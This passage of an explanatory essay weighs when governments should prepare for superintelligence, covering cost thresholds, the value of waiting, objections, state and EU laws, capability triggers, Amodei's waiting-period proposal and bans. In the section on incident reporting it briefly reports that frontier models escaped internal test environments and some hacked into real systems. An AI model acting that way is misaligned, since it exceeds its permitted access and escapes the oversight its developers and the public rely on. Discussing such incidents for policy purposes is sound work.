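| Preparation works better | 1 | 200 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Preparation works worse | 1 | 200 | 1% | 50% |
| Preparation hardly works | 1 | 200 | 0.4% | Never worth buying |

How well preparation works matters as much as the probability of superintelligence and is harder to estimate, though people argue mostly about the probability. Engineers can learn from past floods how much damage a wall prevents, but nobody has prepared for superintelligence before, so the 5% figure for how much preparation would help is a guess.

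The loss is also an average, so a figure of $200 billion could mean a 10% chance that superintelligence costs the country $2 trillion and a 90% chance that it does no harm.

Some preparations have benefits even without superintelligence. If the $1 billion brings $500 million of ordinary benefits, such as fewer cyberattacks, the net cost halves and the threshold falls to 5%. If the ordinary benefits cover the whole cost, the country should go ahead even if it thinks superintelligence is impossible. A measure is robust if it is worth having whether AI progress is slow or fast.

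On the original figures, even Ege Erdil's relatively cautious estimate of about 20% before 2029 is twice the threshold. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should still refuse to pay. Timing also matters, because a team with five years of funding may help only if superintelligence arrives within those five years. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance by 2039 could therefore reasonably vote against funding it.

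### Is it better to wait for more evidence?

A plan can pass this test and still be worth postponing, because a government that waits may learn that it doesn't need to spend the money. Suppose the chance of superintelligence is 20%, the other figures stay the same, and in two years everyone will know for certain whether it is coming.

| Choice | Average cost ($ billion) | Average saving ($ billion) | Net gain ($ billion) |
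|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything now | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wait, if delay does no harm | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Wait, if delay halves the effect | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Spend a fifth now on the slowest work, and the rest only if needed | 0.36 | 2 | 1.64 |

If delay does no harm, waiting is best, because there is an 80% chance that the country will never have to pay. In general, waiting beats spending everything now only when the share of the effect lost through delay is less than

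C × (1 − p) / (p × e × L)

If the chance of superintelligence is 20%, the loss from delay must reach 40% to justify planning now. If the chance is 50%, a loss of 10% is enough.

The last row of the table is the most useful in practice. It assumes that spending a fifth of the money on things such as hiring a core staff and drafting a law is enough to prevent any harm from delay. A government that can divide its plans this way should start the slow parts and postpone the rest.

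Real evidence is also less clear than in this example, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. If people will still be arguing about it in two years, waiting is worth less than the table suggests.

How much a delay would matter depends on how long preparations take and how fast AI improves. This table shows how many months four past efforts took and how much METR's time horizon would grow in that time, at its recent and older rates.

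| Preparation | Time taken | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from first bill to taking effect | 12 months | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| Britain's AI testing body, from announcement to first published results | 13 months | 12-fold | 4-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act, from first bill to taking effect | 22 months | 70-fold | 9-fold |
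| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models | 64 months | over 200,000-fold | over 500-fold |

No trend is likely to continue through a 200,000-fold increase, so the last row shows only that the EU's process took far longer than any warning a fast trend would give. The third row is more worrying because it covers a realistic length of time.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Events in autumn 2026 partly support the comparison. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's increasingly urgent warnings "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". The comparison fits California less well, since the state took a year to act.

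Legislatures can move much faster in a crisis. In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banks, and President Bush signed the law 13 days later. But the Treasury already employed people who understood banks. Congress could pass an emergency AI law just as quickly, but it could not produce several hundred experienced model testers in two weeks. Early money is therefore better spent on building expertise than on drafting detailed legislation.

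### Could advanced AI do the preparing?

Some people who expect superintelligence would leave most of the work on our other problems to it. They reason that it can solve those problems better than we can if it is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, and that the problems won't matter if it is misaligned and takes over.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, paying people to search for drugs by hand today has limited value. They also see little point in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. But they give several reasons why other work can't wait.

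Some dangers could arise before AI is capable enough to deal with them. For example, a general or a chief executive might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. A more capable system built later could not easily undo the coup, because the people who carried it out would control that system.

Opportunities to prepare can also disappear. Countries are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last important space treaty has hardly changed in nearly 60 years, so a clause negotiators add today might still apply when AI-run industry makes asteroid mining practical.

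Superintelligence might not remove the delays in human institutions. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually hold office for years. Whoever is in charge when superintelligence arrives will have to make decisions using what they already know.

The last reason is that nobody yet knows who will win, so the United States and China might both have reason to make a deal now. Whichever built superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting wealth to a 20% chance of all of it, since the first 20% would already make it enormously rich. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to make the deal.

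This last argument has a serious weakness, because the winner would also have no reason to keep the deal and the loser might be unable to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard, though they hope AI could help. The arguments about office-holders and expertise are stronger because they don't depend on anyone keeping a promise.

Early work can also determine whether leaders can use AI's help at all. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best public models. An official who has never worked with such a system may distrust its advice in an emergency, or trust it too much.

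### Objections to planning early

The threshold formula can be abused. If someone claims that superintelligence could destroy a future worth a million trillion dollars, and that a $1 billion programme would remove a thousandth of the danger, the threshold falls to one in a million. Almost any programme would meet a threshold that low. Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) makes fun of this reasoning. An unarmed mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal such a vast reward for his wallet that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth seems to justify handing it over.

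This objection defeats arguments that depend on a tiny probability nobody can estimate, because it is then just as easy to imagine the programme causing the disaster, perhaps by alarming a rival country. The invented case above uses a probability of 10% and a loss the size of a bad hurricane, so the objection does not apply to it. A finance ministry can guard against the error by capping the assumed loss at something within historical experience. It should be suspicious of any measure that passes only without the cap.

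Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a different objection in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He thinks small technical and political details could completely change what superintelligence is like, so much of the policy people design for it today is "bound to miss the point". Detailed proposals have also been easy to misunderstand, and most have turned out not to apply. He would wait until human-level AI is in wide use, when policymakers will know more about where the technology is heading and voters will care more about it.

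In terms of the formula, Leicht argues that e is close to zero for most specific plans. It could even be negative if a law written for one kind of AI protects a worse kind, in which case no probability of superintelligence would justify the plan. He is probably right about detailed plans. A government writing rules in 2019 for the AI systems of 2026 would have been unlikely to mention agents that run for days.

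But Leicht's advice to wait assumes that superintelligence will come at least a few years after human-level AI, and he says his argument doesn't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 and 2028, there may be only months to make informed policy. Leicht also expects human-level AI to disrupt jobs, alliances and governments so much that sound decisions become difficult. He therefore supports early planning too, but for institutions rather than the AI itself, and wants people to start now on protecting workers, widening access to AI and helping governments understand it.

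O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, worries that planning for superintelligence could displace work on present risks. Governments could in theory address both, but they have limited money and attention. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any that existed, so they did little to constrain the products the companies were already selling. He also warns that fear of superintelligence could justify costly policies, such as licences that small developers can't afford, and could move decisions to national security forums, where civil rights groups aren't represented.

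The objection about attention holds when the same people would have to do both jobs. If a regulator moves 10 of its 50 experts from investigating wrongly refused benefit claims to working on superintelligence, C should include the claims that nobody investigates as a result. The objection is weaker against measures that serve both purposes, such as testing models or requiring companies to report accidents. Some of O'Shaughnessy's technical reasons for doubt are also out of date. He wrote that "Perhaps in the future, evidence will emerge" that superintelligence is more than science fiction, and three years later there is a good deal more evidence that it could be.

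False alarms can also do harm. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Leaders who announce that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 could do similar harm if it doesn't, particularly if they have asked voters to make sacrifices.

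If a minister says there is a 20% chance of superintelligence and it doesn't arrive, many voters will think the minister was wrong, even though that outcome doesn't disprove the forecast. This is a strong reason to avoid specific dates and emergency measures that would look foolish later. It is a much weaker reason to avoid measures that are useful in the meantime, such as learning how to test AI models, which few people would resent.

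### Measures with different costs

These objections are stronger against some responses than others. The table lists the main responses roughly in order of how much a country would regret them if superintelligence turned out to be decades away.

| Response | Cost if superintelligence is decades away | Dependence on short timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, incident reporting and scenario exercises | Small, with benefits for today's AI | Very little |
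| Measures triggered by observed abilities | Designing the thresholds and running the tests | Some, because the thresholds must be ready in time |
| A waiting period before new models help to build their successors | Some delay to AI research | Moderate |
| Prohibition | Inspections, and perhaps the loss of other useful AI | Affects the urgency more than the merits |

Incident reporting is already useful. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A regulator would want to know about such escapes even if AI never improved again. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the White House has also taken steps to set up an incident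 hotline with China, which would help either country quickly explain an accident that looked like an attack.

Governments have started some planning exercises. In 2023 the British government's science office published five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from AI that disappoints its users to very advanced AI whose safety is in doubt. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 went further, requiring the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for advanced AI, including AGI, and to report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Google DeepMind published a long technical plan for AGI safety in 2025 that treated very powerful AI by 2030 as plausible. The team behind *AI 2027* ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which players acted as governments and companies as AI advanced.

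An exercise takes little more than a few days of people's time. It can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down a data centre, or that two ministries each expect the other to act. However, players cannot learn from it how superintelligence would behave, and a vivid scenario may lead them to prepare only for that scenario. Running several very different scenarios, as the British did, reduces this risk.

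### Laws already in place

Three American states and the European Union have laws that require some monitoring and reporting. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the state laws, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois audits, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) covers the European Commission's powers.

| Law | Dates | Main duties and powers |
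|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
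| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits of large developers |
| European Union, AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks; the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

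For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation of New York's law, compared with $1.5 billion under the EU's. New York's law may still influence such a company, because investors and customers will read the reports.

All four laws would be defensible even if superintelligence were impossible, because AI can already help hackers. They mostly require companies to disclose, test and report, so a company that followed them could still use each new model immediately to build a better one. The reports would help officials see that progress was speeding up but would not slow it down.

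Companies have also made voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that it recommends internal controls on dangerous abilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Several of the companies were already doing some of this. Despite its title, the accord is about AI in general, and Trump has ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence".

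### Measures triggered by what AI can do

A government that doubts short timelines can agree now on what it will do if AI reaches a certain level. Holden Karnofsky calls such promises "if-then commitments". As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, they need not slow AI down unless the condition is met, so until then they only require designing and running tests for whether it has been. Sceptics should expect little burden from these commitments, because they think the condition won't be met for decades.

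An agreed trigger also helps when progress comes in small steps, none of which seems to require a response. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest dating the start of an intelligence explosion from the point when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. With such a threshold, officials would not have to decide during a crisis which alarming reports to take seriously.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to use such a trigger. METR's central estimate put the company almost exactly at its own threshold for AI speeding up its research, but the range of plausible figures was wide. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has said it meets the threshold, though its stock-market filing was less definite. If the best outside assessment so far can't establish whether a company has met the threshold, a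 law that depends on that threshold will lead to years of argument.

One remedy is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level and act on reasonable suspicion. This causes more false alarms, so the first response should be mild, such as an outside inspection. The response also has to be ready before the trigger is reached, because a threshold is of little use to a ministry that has no one to send.

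### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier of AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, lists its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
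- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- If a model's abilities passed a threshold without matching gains in safety, the law would block its training or use.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes to pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. During that time, the company may still use the model for safety and security work.

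A wait means a company's research always relies on slightly older AI. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model 14 days behind has a horizon about 8% shorter, and one 60 to 90 days behind has a horizon about 32% to 43% shorter. At today's pace, even the longer wait would slow research only somewhat, because people and older models would keep working.

The wait would matter much more in an intelligence explosion. If each generation of AI could build the next in a few days, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait up to 26. A longer wait would therefore work rather like a triggered measure, imposing a modest burden if progress is slow and slowing it greatly if it is extremely fast. Anthropic's version would do little in either case, though the company says it may lengthen the wait.

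Companies might avoid the rule by improving a model in many small steps, none of them "significant". The rule could also help foreign rivals catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead if it delayed them by the full 90 days.

Amodei has also discussed limiting how much computing power companies may use for AI research. According to CyberScoop, he prefers to block training until safeguards have caught up, because this gives companies a reason to build safer models. He suggests that a federal agency, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is needed. The agency would then hold a great deal of power, and it would need staff with enough expertise to challenge the companies' researchers.

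In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) is too sweeping in writing that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day, though companies that want limits can still disagree about which ones. When Anthropic earlier floated a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine.

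California may act before Congress does. On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that, from April 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing power the largest developers could devote to frontier AI research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. It would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and trained at least one very large model, so small firms would be exempt. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill, and they advised one of the groups sponsoring it.

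### Prohibition

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to go much further. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that they should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so.

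The threshold formula is a poor guide to a ban, because the main cost of a ban is the loss of superintelligence's benefits. A country loses those benefits only if someone would otherwise have built it. The probability of superintelligence therefore affects the costs and the savings equally, and it cancels out. Let d be the chance that superintelligence would end in disaster, L the loss if it did, and B the benefit if it didn't. A ban that worked perfectly and cost nothing to enforce would be worthwhile when

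d × L > (1 − d) × B, which means d > B / (B + L)

If the disaster would be as bad as the benefits would be good, a ban is justified when the chance of disaster is above 50%. If the disaster would be ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. A temporary ban has a lower threshold, because it only delays the benefits. People who agree about timelines can still disagree about a ban because they disagree about the danger.

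Amodei rejects even a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits will be great and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

The formula also leaves out enforcement, which costs money even if superintelligence is impossible. To ban superintelligence, governments would have to restrict the training that might lead to it, rather than wait to see whether a finished system outthinks everyone. They could lose useful medical or scientific AI as a result. If only some countries obeyed the ban, the others might be the ones to develop superintelligence.

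Supporters of a ban would therefore need ways to track advanced chips, inspect data centres and measure what models can do. Amodei's plan would need much the same inspectors and tests, which would take years to put in place. A government undecided about a ban has good reason to start on them, because without them it could not enforce a ban if it later decided one was necessary.
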